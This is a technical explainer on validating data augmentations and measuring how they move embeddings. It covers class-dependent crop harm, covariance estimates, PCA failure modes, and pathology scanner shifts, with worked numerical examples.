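Rotation that turns a 6 into a 9 is a starker case. It is harmless when the task is to detect whether a page contains any digits, but it changes the correct answer when the task is to read a postcode. Suppose a dataset has as many 6s as 9s, and their embeddings lie a distance $d$ apart along some axis. A half turn moves every 6 by $d$ in one direction and every 9 by $d$ in the other. The average displacement is zero, so the average alone does not reveal the problem. However, the average squared displacement is $d^2$, and PCA will rank the axis that separates 6 from 9 as a leading nuisance direction. A ten-degree tilt would not cause this problem, so a decision to allow or reject rotation should specify the angle.

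### Crops and the classes they harm

A random crop keeps a randomly chosen piece of a picture and enlarges it to the original size. If the piece is small, it may miss the object altogether. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun showed in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022) that this risk differs between classes. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They lowered the smallest permitted crop from 100% of the picture to 8%, and averaged 20 trained models at each setting. Average accuracy rose as they allowed smaller crops, but accuracy on the class "academic gown" fell steadily from 62% to 40%, and random crops lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. When they reused the frozen network to identify species in the iNaturalist collection, random crops lowered accuracy on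 one class from 70% to 30%.

To find out why, they showed crops of different sizes to six pretrained networks and recorded how often each class was still recognised. Averaged over all classes, cropping seemed to preserve the label until less than 30% of the picture remained. Some classes were still recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others were recognised less often once only about 50% remained. The fragile classes were largely the same across the six networks. Blanking out part of the picture and distorting its colours produced the same pattern.

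These results do not prove that every harmed class had lost its meaning, because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that does not alter the pictures, also lowered accuracy on some classes. In the researchers' statistical test, at 95% confidence, crops failed to raise accuracy in 4.5% of the classes and weight decay failed to do so in 30.3%. When a class's accuracy falls, someone has to look at its altered pictures to determine whether they have kept their meaning.

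A year later, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* that much of the harm came from the labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, though many pictures show several objects or fit several names. The researchers rescored the models with revised labels, in which human annotators had accepted every plausible answer. For the 50 classes that crops had hurt most, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. On "barn spider", the strongest crops now gave the best result.

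They then examined the confusions that strong crops had made worse in the most affected classes, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable:

| Kind of confusion | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related objects | frying pan and wok | 53% |
| Objects that appear together | academic gown and mortarboard | 21% |
| Two names for much the same thing | sunglass and sunglasses | 16% |
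| Unrelated objects | bath towel and pillow | 10% |

Only the sunglasses are purely a matter of labelling. In the other cases, cropping can bring two classes closer together. For example, a crop of a car image may show only a wheel. Because the crop keeps the label "car", the network learns to call wheels cars, and accuracy falls on the class "wheel", even though crops of the wheel images themselves may be fine.

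This explains why an earlier repair had failed. Balestriero and colleagues had stopped cropping pictures from the classes that cropping harmed, but those classes did not recover. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the crops for the classes that the model had begun to assign to other classes' pictures, "car" in this example. For each of these classes, they chose the crop strength that gave the fewest total mistakes, counting both the class's own pictures that the model mislabeled and other pictures that it wrongly assigned to the class. Changing 50 classes in this way raised accuracy on the harmed group from 53.9% to 56.3% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. When they reran the earlier repair, accuracy on the harmed group was 43.0%.

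Displacements have the same problem. A crop that reduces a car to a wheel moves the car's embedding towards those of wheels, along a direction that the classifier needs to tell cars from wheels. People asked "Is this still a car?" may well say yes because they know what the wheel belongs to, so it is better to ask them what the picture shows.

### When the background outlasts the bird

A crop or a blur can also damage the object more than its surroundings. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, using datasets where each picture has a class and a second attribute that correlates with it. In Waterbirds, for example, the class is landbird or waterbird and the attribute is a land or water background.

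Researchers applied the usual augmentations of self-supervised learning to images and trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of groups in the augmented images. If the augmentations remove the difference between two groups, no classifier can separate the groups, so a high error rate suggests that the difference is gone.

| Dataset | Error when only the class differs | Error when only the attribute differs |
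|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% |
| CelebA (faces) | 10.4% | 3.7% |
| Coloured digits | 31.6% | 8.3% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% |

In all four datasets, the attribute could be identified more reliably than the class in the altered pictures. The error rate is only a proxy for the augmentations' effect, because two kinds of bird may be harder to tell apart than a pond and a wood even in unaltered pictures. The augmentations caused only the error above the rate for unaltered pictures.

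Encoders trained on such views did badly on unusual combinations. On Waterbirds, a classifier built on the embeddings was only 48.3% accurate in its worst group, even though it was trained on balanced data. Balancing the groups during the encoder's training changed that accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.0 points, depending on the method, and lowered worst-group accuracy on another dataset by up to 19.4 points.

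For somebody measuring displacements, this is about the worst case, because the projection would delete the bird and keep the pond.

### Edits to text

A paraphrase can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A check based on word overlap would accept "The drug reduced deaths" as a paraphrase of "The drug did not reduce deaths" because the two share most of their words. This error is harmless when sorting articles by subject, but when checking facts it is as bad as turning a 6 into a 9. Hedges are even easier to lose. Changing "may reduce deaths" to "reduces deaths" keeps the topic and reads well, but it changes the answer if the task is to judge how certain a claim is.

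Careful instructions do not fully solve the problem, because the attributes of a text are connected. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and guide its training. The scores should depend on qualities such as accuracy and relevance, but they often come to depend on length or formatting. Srivastava and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to make a single quality better or worse, but other attributes changed too. A clearer answer, for instance, may also be longer. A change of style can also alter the content, so they distrusted paraphrases as a source of pairs with equal content.

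Their alternative needs no rewriting. They take two existing answers and attach both to a question that has nothing to do with either. Imagine two explanations of photosynthesis, one long and clear, the other short and muddled, offered in reply to a question about train times. Neither is any use, so they deserve the same score, and any difference in score must come from something that should not count. Nobody has to list the irrelevant attributes beforehand. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, training on such a neutral pair minimises

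$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training also includes the rewritten answers with their original questions, so that the model goes on rewarding real improvements.

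With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, the method ranked pairs of answers correctly 87.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. An ordinary reward model scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also used augmented data, scored 82.5%. The largest gain over RRM was on safety questions, from 74.7% to 87.1%. Results were less consistent with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, and the method scored 3.1 points lower than RRM on difficult chat questions.

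The researchers also compared different kinds of neutral pair, and training with any kind worked better than training with none. Pairs with irrelevant questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, which rewords or clutters the inputs without changing their meaning, the best results came from pairs made by rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one.

Pairs with irrelevant questions are nevertheless a poor source of displacements. The two explanations of photosynthesis are equal only as replies to a question about trains. A projection applies to every input, so removing the difference between them would also remove clarity when the question is about photosynthesis. The warning about connected attributes still applies, so after an edit meant to change only the tone, it is worth also measuring the length and the number of hedges and negations.

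### Taking strengths from measured variation

Relabelling shows when an alteration is too strong to preserve meaning, but not whether it resembles variation that occurs in practice. To check that, one can measure how much real inputs vary, as Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) did for microscope slides in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*.

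Pathologists usually stain tissue with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The shades differ between laboratories and scanners. Schoenpflug and colleagues model the colour of each pixel through its optical density, a measure of how much light the tissue absorbs:

$$-\log\frac{I}{I_0} \approx i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R$$

Here $I$ is the brightness of the pixel in each colour channel, and $I_0$ is that of the light source. The vectors $s_H$ and $s_E$ are the colours of the two stains, and $i_H$ and $i_E$ are the amounts of each at that pixel. The last term is the residual left after accounting for the stains. To imitate another laboratory, one keeps the pattern of stain amounts across the slide, scales it, and substitutes that laboratory's stain colours.

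The formula also shows how changing the stain colours can hide tissue structure. If both stains have the same colour $s$, the first two terms become $(i_H + i_E)s$, so the image shows only the total amount of stain. A nucleus full of hematoxylin then looks the same as a neighbouring area with as much eosin. A change meant to affect only style has removed content, and the formula alone isn't enough to determine how similar the colours can safely become.

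Schoenpflug and colleagues based their limits on a public dataset of the same tissue processed with many stains and scanners. The part they used had 91 combinations. They excluded two staining conditions with overnight exposure to hematoxylin as unrealistically intense. They took four reference conditions from the rest: weak staining, strong staining, similar stain colours (5.0° between the two stain vectors) and distinct stain colours (15.9°). They measured the stains on each test slide, recomputed the slide under each condition, and ran the models on the results.

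They tested 306 models that predict a genetic feature of bowel tumours, using slides from 738 patients. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the feature above a random patient without it. On the original slides, the AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The gap between a model's best and worst condition ranged from 0.007 to 0.079, and was only slightly smaller for accurate models than for the others. The largest single drop, 0.078, occurred when the stain colours were similar, though the median change in that condition was only 0.006. Structure would be hardest to see in that condition, but we cannot tell from the scores whether it had disappeared or the models were merely sensitive to unfamiliar colours.

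Measured limits can be wrong. On some test slides, the angle between the stains reached 23.6°, well beyond the library's distinct condition. The simulation also shrinks the unexplained term to a hundredth of its size, which would nearly erase a brown pigment. The researchers acknowledge that blood and heavily pigmented tissue need a better model. They also note that real differences in staining can change the visible form of the tissue. The simulation omits these changes because it is designed to preserve structure.

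### Why rare failures matter

Even if an alteration preserves meaning 95% of the time, the failures can strongly affect the directions PCA finds, because PCA ranks directions by squared movement, which gives great weight to rare, large displacements.

Suppose that 5% of crops lose the object and move the embedding 10 units along a content axis, while the other 95% do not move it along that axis at all. The mean squared movement there is

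$$0.05 \times 10^2 = 5$$

A harmless colour shift with a standard deviation of 2 moves the embeddings of nearly all the pictures, but it contributes only $2^2 = 4$ along its own axis. The content axis has 5, so it ranks higher. Subtracting the mean does not change this order. Even if all the failures point the same way, the mean is 0.5, and the variance along the content axis is still 5 − 0.25 = 4.75.

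In general, failures at rate $p$ and distance $d$ outrank a harmless movement with standard deviation $\sigma$ when $pd^2 > \sigma^2$. Failures that move the embedding 10 units match the colour shift at a rate of 4%, and failures that move it 20 units match it at only 1%. The worst failures probably also move the embedding furthest, since a picture that has lost its object may end up among pictures of something else.

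Checking only a few crops will often miss failures that occur 5% of the time. In a sample of 20 crops, the chance of seeing no failures is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. It takes about 60 crops to bring that chance below 5%.

### A checking procedure

The following steps combine the checks that caught failures in the studies above.

1. **State the task and list what determines the answer.** If colour or orientation is on the list, leave out alterations that change it.
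2. **Sweep the strength.** For crops, one might keep 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the picture. Test each alteration alone before combining it with others.
3. **Relabel a sample at each strength.** Show people the altered inputs without the originals, ask what they see, and allow several answers as well as "can't tell". Mix in some unaltered inputs to find out how often people disagree with the labels anyway.
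4. **Report failures by class.** Record which class each failed input came from and which class it now resembles.
5. **Set the limit.** Stop below the strength at which failures begin in the most fragile class, and stay within the range that real inputs cover.

A separate model can relabel far more inputs than people can, but it may be right for the wrong reason. For example, a network that recognises ducks by the ponds around them will still label a crop "duck" when it contains only water. Puli and colleagues used deliberately corrupted inputs, such as pictures cut into patches and shuffled, to expose this kind of dependence. If the corruption removes the meaning, any prediction better than chance must rely on something else. The same kind of input can test the relabelling model. If the model still recognises ducks in shuffled pictures, its label for a crop is weak evidence that the crop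 shows a duck. The test isn't perfect, because a single patch may still show a duck's bill.

Counting failures by class also makes them easier to find. If a dataset has ten equal classes and 5% of all crops fail, the failures may all be in one class, where half the crops would be bad. Ten crops from that class would almost certainly reveal the problem. Relabelling is too coarse for content that comes in degrees, such as the length of a bill, so one should measure it before and after the alteration.

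People who train their own network can also check their transformations by training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend. The comparison counts both the pictures from each class that a model misclassifies and the pictures it wrongly assigns to that class.

### Analysing alterations separately

One might object that no transformation will pass these checks perfectly, because some crops will miss the object and some paraphrases will drop a "not". If a failure rate of a few per cent can mislead PCA, a strict standard would rule out every transformation.

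One need not pool all the displacements. Xiao and colleagues applied this idea to training. Their method creates several views of each picture and gives certain pairs the same value for one setting, so that two views may share an angle but differ in colour. It then trains several embedding spaces on top of a shared network, one that ignores every alteration and others that each stay sensitive to exactly one. A later task can use whichever information it needs. When they added rotation in this way, the method identified the angle with 65.2% accuracy, compared with 43.3% for the ordinary method with rotation, and named objects with 80.2% accuracy, compared with 79.4%. On iNaturalist, accuracy rose from 36.2% for the ordinary method to 46.1% for the combined spaces, but the combined version had also trained on rotation, so the separation may not account for the whole gain.

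With displacements, separation is much simpler and requires no training. One computes a covariance matrix for the colour shifts and another for the crops. In the example above, the colour matrix has its largest variance, 4, along the colour axis. The bad crops still spoil the crop matrix, whose largest variance is along the content axis, but they don't affect the colour matrix. An engineer who sorts pictures of vehicles can therefore remove the colour direction and leave the crop directions alone, and one who identifies flowers can keep the colour direction.

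Analysing transformations separately misses harm that arises only when they are combined. A bird may still be recognisable by its colour after a crop that leaves only a patch of plumage, or by its shape after a colour shift, but applying both transformations removes both clues. If the views used later will combine transformations, the relabelled sample has to combine them too.

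## Measuring how embeddings move

After choosing an alteration and checking that it preserves meaning, one can measure how far and in which directions it moves the embeddings. The distance moved must be compared with the typical distance between the embeddings of different inputs, because a movement of 5 units is large in a network that places most photographs 6 units apart and negligible in one that places them 600 units apart. One therefore computes two covariance matrices, one for the differences between views of a single input and one for the differences between inputs.

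### Within-input and between-input covariance

Take $n$ inputs, make $m$ views of each with one kind of alteration, and let $z_{ij}$ be the embedding of view $j$ of input $i$. Then:

1. Average the embeddings of each input's views to get its mean, $\bar z_i$.
2. Subtract that mean from the embedding of each view to get the view's deviation.
3. Pool the deviations of all the inputs to get the within-input covariance, $S_a$.
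4. Compute the covariance $C$ of the $n$ means, and subtract $S_a/m$ to get the between-input covariance, $S_b$.

In symbols, with $\bar z$ for the average of all the means:

$$S_a = \frac{1}{n(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(z_{ij}-\bar z_i)(z_{ij}-\bar z_i)^\top$$

$$S_b = C - \frac{1}{m}S_a, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar z_i-\bar z)(\bar z_i-\bar z)^\top$$

The first divisor contains $m-1$ because each input's deviations sum to zero, so any one of them can be computed from the others. Step 4 includes the subtraction because an average over a few views still contains some of their chance variation, which makes the means look more spread out than they are.

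Suppose that three photographs have two views each, and that along some direction their embeddings lie at 8 and 12, 15 and 17, and 21 and 23. The squared deviations from each photograph's mean add up to 12, and dividing by 3 × (2 − 1) gives the within-input variance, $S_a = 4$. The means are 10, 16 and 22, with variance 36. Averaging two views keeps half of the within-input variance, so $S_b = 36 - 4/2 = 34$. With few inputs, the subtraction can leave a negative variance along some directions. A true variance can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that there is too little data to measure $S_b$ there.

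*LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two matrices to evaluate encoders without labels, treating each clean image as its own class.

### Why each view needs its own input for comparison

Step 2 compares views of the same input. Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) showed why this matters in *SCORPION*. They digitised 48 slides of stained tissue on five scanners, aligned the scans, and cut ten regions from each slide, which gave 480 regions in five versions each. They embedded every image with a network trained on ordinary photographs and plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. The points from the five scanners overlapped so much that the scanner's effect was hard to see. Ryu and colleagues then plotted the difference between each image's embedding and that of the same region on a reference scanner, and the scanners separated clearly.

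Suppose that differences in tissue spread the embeddings along some direction with a standard deviation of 10, and that a scanner shifts each embedding along it by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Without pairs, the shifted and unshifted embeddings form two clouds that overlap almost completely, because their centres are only 2 apart. With pairs, subtracting each unshifted embedding from its shifted partner cancels the differences in tissue. The results have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so if they follow a normal distribution, only about 2% fall below zero.

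With enough images, one could compare the scanners' average embeddings without pairs if every scanner had scanned the same mix of tissue. But hospitals scan different patients, so the mix is seldom the same, and a difference between two averages would reflect the disease as well as the scanner.

Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, tested two pathology encoders, Prost40M and DistillPath, on the SCORPION images. For each image from another scanner, they looked for the nearest of 80 regions on the reference scanner. The nearest region was the same piece of tissue 93.9% of the time with Prost40M and 99.8% with DistillPath. Changing the scanner usually moved an embedding less than the distance to any other tissue, so the movement is easy to miss in an unpaired plot.

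Pairs need careful alignment. If two scans are a few pixels out of line, the mismatch counts as movement caused by the scanner.

### What to subtract

There are three things one might record for each view:

| Recorded quantity | Its average square | A shift shared by all views of an input |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the input's mean | $S_a$, after the $m-1$ correction | Lost |
| Difference between two views | $2S_a$ | Lost |
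| Displacement from the original | $S_a$ plus the square of the shift | Kept |

Two views of the same image vary independently, so their difference has twice the covariance of either view. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) used this in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* to estimate both matrices from two views per image. They halved the covariance of the differences to get $S_a$. To get $S_b$, they subtracted a quarter of the differences' covariance from the covariance of the two-view averages, which is the formula above with $m = 2$.

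Only displacements measure how far the views lie from the original. Suppose that three strengths of blur move a photograph's embedding from 0 to 4, 5 and 6 along some direction. The deviations are −1, 0 and 1, with a variance of 1, while the mean square of the displacements is about 26. Displacements are better if a classifier learned from sharp photographs and will have to handle blurred ones. For random colour shifts that are as often warm as cool, the average view stays close to the original, so the choice matters less. Deviations suit cases like the five scanners, where no version can be singled out as the original.

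A shift can also disappear at the next step, because standard PCA subtracts the average of all the vectors it receives. Suppose that an alteration moves every embedding along one direction by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean square along that direction is

$$3^2 + 1^2 = 10$$

but the variance is 1. If the displacements along a second direction have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, their variance and mean square are both 4. Standard PCA ranks the second direction first, 4 to 1. Without centring, the first direction wins, 10 to 4.

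Kirti and Zylberberg stacked the displacements from all their distortions and applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the same directions as PCA except that it does not itself subtract the mean. In *Augmentation Component Analysis*, Han, Ye and Zhan (2022) applied uncentred PCA to vectors of the probabilities of an image's possible views, because the origin matters for those vectors. The origin also matters for displacements, since a displacement of zero means that the embedding did not move.

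Shared shifts can be large. In the experiment by Hou and Huang, the average distance between an image's embedding and its partner on the reference scanner was 18.65 with Prost40M. Subtracting each scanner's mean shift, learned from other slides, reduced it to 11.33. With DistillPath, the distance fell from 17.55 to 13.81. Centring the displacements scanner by scanner would have removed this shared shift before the search for directions began.

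Subtracting a single mean shift for all the scanners helped less, reducing the Prost40M distance to 14.13, so the scanners must shift the embeddings in partly different directions. Centring a pool of several alterations removes only their overall average, and the differences between their mean shifts remain as variance. It is simplest to record each alteration's mean shift as a separate vector, alongside the covariance around it.

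### How many inputs

With 100 inputs and 5 views each, there are 500 embeddings but at most 400 independent deviations, since each input contributes only four. In a 1,024-dimensional space, $S_a$ therefore has zero variance in at least 624 dimensions, even if the alteration moves embeddings there. $S_b$ has zero variance in at least 925, because 100 means vary along at most 99 independent directions.

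Too few deviations also exaggerate the leading directions. Suppose that an alteration moves embeddings equally in all 1,024 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each. For normally distributed deviations, random-matrix theory predicts that the largest variance measured from 400 of them will be about

$$\left(1+\sqrt{1024/400}\right)^2 = 2.6^2 \approx 6.8$$

PCA would report a strong leading direction where none exists.

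Li and colleagues note that the error in such a covariance matrix grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $N$ the number of images, so halving the error takes four times as many images. They computed a single score from the two matrices, using between 16 and 50,000 images, and found that a few hundred to a few thousand brought it close to its value on the full set. This is encouraging, but a search for directions may need more images, because the score averages over all directions and can settle long before the individual directions do.

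For a fixed number of embeddings, more views per input yield more deviations. With 500 embeddings, 50 inputs with ten views each give 450 deviations, while 250 inputs with two views each give 250. The second design may still be better because it covers five times as many photographs, which differ in how they respond to a crop. Adding inputs is often easy because the method needs no labels, but the inputs should be independent. Ten regions from one slide share a patient and a stain, so the 480 regions in SCORPION provide less information than 480 independent inputs would.

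A standard remedy for thin data is shrinkage, which mixes the measured matrix with a plain one:

$$(1-\alpha)\,S_a + \alpha\,\tau I$$

Here $\tau$ is the average variance over all directions and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If two directions have variances of 9 and 1, then $\tau = 5$, and $\alpha = 0.2$ changes the variances to 8.2 and 1.8. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a common version, estimates $\alpha$ from the data. Shrinkage removes the false zeros, which would cause problems in any later step that inverts $S_a$. Thilak and colleagues added a small multiple of $I$ to their within-input matrix before inverting it. But this kind of shrinkage doesn't change the principal components or their order, so it cannot correct a wrong direction. Correcting one requires more inputs or starting with fewer dimensions.

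To find out whether the directions are stable, split the inputs at random into two halves and compute the leading $k$ directions from each. With the directions as the columns of $V_1$ and $V_2$, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert V_1^\top V_2\rVert_F^2$$

that is, the sum of the squared entries of $V_1^\top V_2$, divided by $k$. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace. For ten random directions in 1,024 dimensions, it is about 0.01. It is better to compare whole subspaces than single directions, since two directions with nearly equal variance may swap places or mix between the halves without any harm.

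The split has to keep related inputs together. Hou and Huang kept all the scans of a slide on the same side of every split. Otherwise, the halves would agree partly because they contained the same tissue. Even a careful split tests only whether a direction is due to chance. If one crop in twenty cuts out the bird, for example, both halves will contain the same misleading direction.

### Layer, pooling and length

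The same blur may move the embedding a long way at one layer of a network and hardly at all at another. Self-supervised networks usually have a projection head, a few extra layers between the main network and the training loss that engineers discard after training. The loss penalizes differences between views at the end of the head, so the layers before the head often retain more information about the alterations.

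Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues tested this in *Guillotine Regularization* (2022), using rendered scenes whose rotation, lighting and floor colour they controlled. They trained a network with SimCLR and used linear regression to predict each factor from each layer. The predictions were most accurate before the head, but the best layer depended on the factor. It was the fourth block of the main network for the object's rotation and the third for the spotlight's colour.

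Later work found that the head's effect depends on the training method. Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, measured the variance of an image's embeddings as the image was rotated. In a public model trained with DINO, which teaches one network to match another's output, the head reduced this variance by a factor of about 1,280. In a model trained with VICReg, whose loss discourages redundant dimensions, the head reduced it only from 0.0471 to 0.0460. The VICReg head even lowered the cosine similarity between embeddings of rotated views.

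A direction found at one layer has no meaning at another, so movement is best measured at the layer whose embeddings the classifier or search engine will use. For a diagnosis, several layers are worth trying.

Many layers also produce a separate vector for each image patch or text token, and one has to combine these into a single embedding. Li and colleagues usually averaged over all positions. Suppose a feature has the values 4, 0, 0, 0 at four positions, and a small shift of the picture changes them to 0, 4, 0, 0. The average stays at 1, but joining the four values into one vector gives a displacement of (−4, 4, 0, 0). Averaging therefore suits tasks in which position does not matter. It also keeps the embedding smaller. When Li and colleagues joined all the positions for one illustration, each embedding had 147,456 numbers.

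A paraphrase may have a different number of tokens from the original text, so one can't always subtract their vectors token by token. One can instead average each text's token vectors or use only the last token's vector, but the last token's vector may change a lot after an edit at the end of a sentence.

Finally, some systems compare embeddings only by angle. If an alteration moves an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the displacement is (3, 4), but the embedding's direction has not changed. For such a system, one should divide every embedding by its length before measuring, which makes this displacement zero. If the classifier uses length, however, normalising would hide a movement that affects its output.

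### Encoders that have learned to ignore an alteration

A small $S_a$ under an alteration used in training shows that the encoder's embedding changes little under that alteration, but it doesn't show that the data lack similar variation. The photographs may still come from ten cameras, each with a different tint, and a colour cast that affects only the edges of the frame may still move the embedding.

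Small movements also need to be compared with $S_b$. In a small network that Chaudhry trained with SimCLR, the head reduced the squared spread of rotated views by a factor of 21.85. The unsquared distances between rotated views shrank by a factor of 4.76, but those between classes also shrank, by a factor of 3.89, so the ratio of between-class distance to rotation distance rose by a factor of only 1.22. In a small transformer, the squared spread fell by a factor of about 4,000, and that ratio rose by a factor of only 1.14.

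Some information about the rotation remained after the head. A linear classifier identified the angle 52.3% of the time before the head and 37.6% after it, while a small neural network managed 55.5% and 43.6%. Chaudhry concludes that the head discards some of the information and tangles up the rest. PCA on displacements could easily miss what is left.

*λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that an ideal encoder's embeddings should still move somewhat under augmentation. It defines "augmentation thickness" as the variation within inputs relative to the variation between them. Too much thickness lets differences between views obscure differences between images. With too little, every view lands almost exactly on its image's mean, so the mean can hold little more than a single view reveals. For example, if a typical crop omits a bird's bill,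 the mean will hold little information about the bill.

When an alteration moves the embeddings little, one can try a greater strength (within the limit that relabelling allows), an earlier layer, or an alteration that training did not use. Using several kinds of alteration also helps. Li and colleagues repeated their measurements with five sets of augmentations. The results agreed well when the set included crops, flips and colour changes, but were less stable with crops alone.

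### Simulated alterations and real recordings

An engineer can simulate a new scanner in seconds, but real image pairs require someone to scan the same slide twice. Ryu and colleagues tested how well simulations prepare a model for real scanners. They trained networks to mark cancerous areas on slides from two scanners, using a different style alteration for each network. They then measured how closely each network's markings agreed across the five SCORPION scanners, with a score of 100 meaning identical markings.

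| Style alteration during training | Average agreement | Agreement for the worst pair of scanners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 75.6 |
| Random colour changes | 86.8 | 78.7 |
| Simulated staining differences | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| Broad colour and brightness patterns borrowed from other images | 88.1 | 82.0 |

Every simulation helped, and the one designed around tissue stains had the best average. Adding a penalty for inconsistent markings raised the best average to 90.3. Some of the remaining gap may come from imperfect alignment, but scanners also differ in focus, compression and optics, which colour changes do not reproduce.

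Real pairs cover fewer kinds of nuisance than augmentation does. Rescanning a finished slide captures the effect of the scanner, but not of how laboratories cut or stain tissue. Even the scanner effect may not carry over to another device. Hou and Huang's mean-shift correction reduced the Prost40M distance from 18.65 to 11.33 when they estimated the shift from the scanner's own pairs, but only to 15.94 when they estimated it from other scanners. They also warn that directions estimated from rescans may contain biological variation. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) describes another collection, with 323 lung cancer specimens scanned on six devices, but nobody has made such a set for most kinds of nuisance.

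Sometimes real recordings come in groups that share the nuisance instead of the content. The short segments of one spoken sentence have the same speaker, microphone and background noise, but different speech sounds. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Recognition via Variational Autoencoder-Based Data Augmentation* therefore averaged the embeddings of each utterance's segments and applied PCA to the averages. The between-group covariance then measures nuisance variation, and the within-group covariance measures content variation. The correction by $S_a/m$ matters here too, since the average over a short utterance still depends partly on its particular sounds.

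A small set of real pairs is enough to check a simulation. One finds the leading directions $V$ from the simulated displacements, then computes the share of the real displacements $\delta$ that lies along them:

$$\frac{\sum \lVert V^\top \delta\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta\rVert^2}$$

If ten directions account for 80% of the squared movement in held-out simulated pairs but only 15% in real ones, the simulation fails to reproduce most of the movement that the real devices cause, even if its directions are stable.

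## When principal component analysis finds the wrong directions

Once the displacements are reliable, PCA can rank their directions by size. It uses no information about why the vectors vary, so a change of lighting counts as much as an equally large difference between a duck and a gull. The first component can therefore be nuisance or content, depending on the input vectors.

### One network, four rankings

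Suppose that a network describes photographs of birds along four perpendicular axes: the shape of the bird, the colour cast, the fine texture (such as grain from the camera's sensor) and the background. Only shape determines the species. The variances between photographs are

$$S_b = \mathrm{diag}(9,\ 1,\ 1,\ 6)$$

where "diag" lists the diagonal entries of a matrix whose other entries are zero. Mild augmentation recolours the pictures, blurs them slightly and trims their edges. It moves the embeddings with variances

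$$S_a = \mathrm{diag}(0.3,\ 2,\ 0.5,\ 0)$$

Strong crops often cut off the bill or the tail, which raises the first entry:

$$S_a = \mathrm{diag}(3,\ 2,\ 0.5,\ 0)$$

Every crop still shows some of the pond or wood behind the bird, so the embeddings never move along the background axis. We also assume that the alterations do not shift the average embedding, so $S_a$ describes the displacements.

One could run PCA on the full set of embeddings, views included, which has covariance $S_b + S_a$. One could also run it on the unaltered photographs of a single species. Suppose that differences between species account for 8 of the 9 units of variance in shape. Suppose they also account for 2 of the 6 units in background, because some species live near water. The variances within one species are then 1, 1, 1 and 4.

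| Vectors given to PCA | Shape | Colour cast | Texture | Background | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All embeddings, mild augmentation | 9.3 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | Shape |
| Photographs of one species | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Background |
| Displacements, mild augmentation | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | Colour cast |
| Displacements, strong crops | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | Shape |

Principal component analysis of all the embeddings finds shape first, because shape varies most between the photographs. That is useful for compression, but deleting the first component removes the information that identifies the species. Within one species, shape hardly varies, so the first component is the background. This can reveal a background that the classifier relies on. If the males and females of a species look different, though, the first component might be plumage.

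Under mild augmentation, the first principal component of the displacements is colour, as intended, and it accounts for 71% of the movement. Under strong crops, shape comes first, with 3 of the 5.5 units, or 55%, and colour drops to second. Projecting out the first component would then remove 9 of the 17 units of variance between photographs, whereas projecting out the colour direction would remove only 1. This mistake is not visible in the variances alone, because in a real network nobody knows which axis is which, and a list that begins 3, 2, 0.5 looks no more suspicious than one that begins 2, 0.5, 0.3.

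Neither set of displacements reveals anything about the background, which never moves and so passes as stable content even if it is spurious.

### Conditions for success

The first component of the displacements is a nuisance direction if the augmentation moves the content little, moves the nuisance factor a lot, and moves the two along different directions. To see why, suppose that there is one nuisance direction $n$ and one content direction $c$, each of length one, and that the movements along them are independent, with variances $\nu$ and $\kappa$:

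$$S_a = \nu\, nn^\top + \kappa\, cc^\top$$

If $n$ and $c$ are perpendicular, they are the two principal components, and $n$ comes first when the colour variance $\nu$ is greater than the shape variance $\kappa$. With mild augmentation, $\nu$ is 2 and $\kappa$ is 0.3. Strong crops raise $\kappa$ to 3, which puts $c$ first, and rare but severe failures can have the same effect.

Keeping $\kappa$ small isn't enough if $\nu$ is small too. Suppose training has made the network insensitive to most changes of colour, so that the colour variance under mild augmentation falls from 2 to 0.1. Texture (0.5) now comes first, shape (0.3) second and colour last. Deleting the first two directions therefore removes the bird's shape, even though the augmentation is as mild as before.

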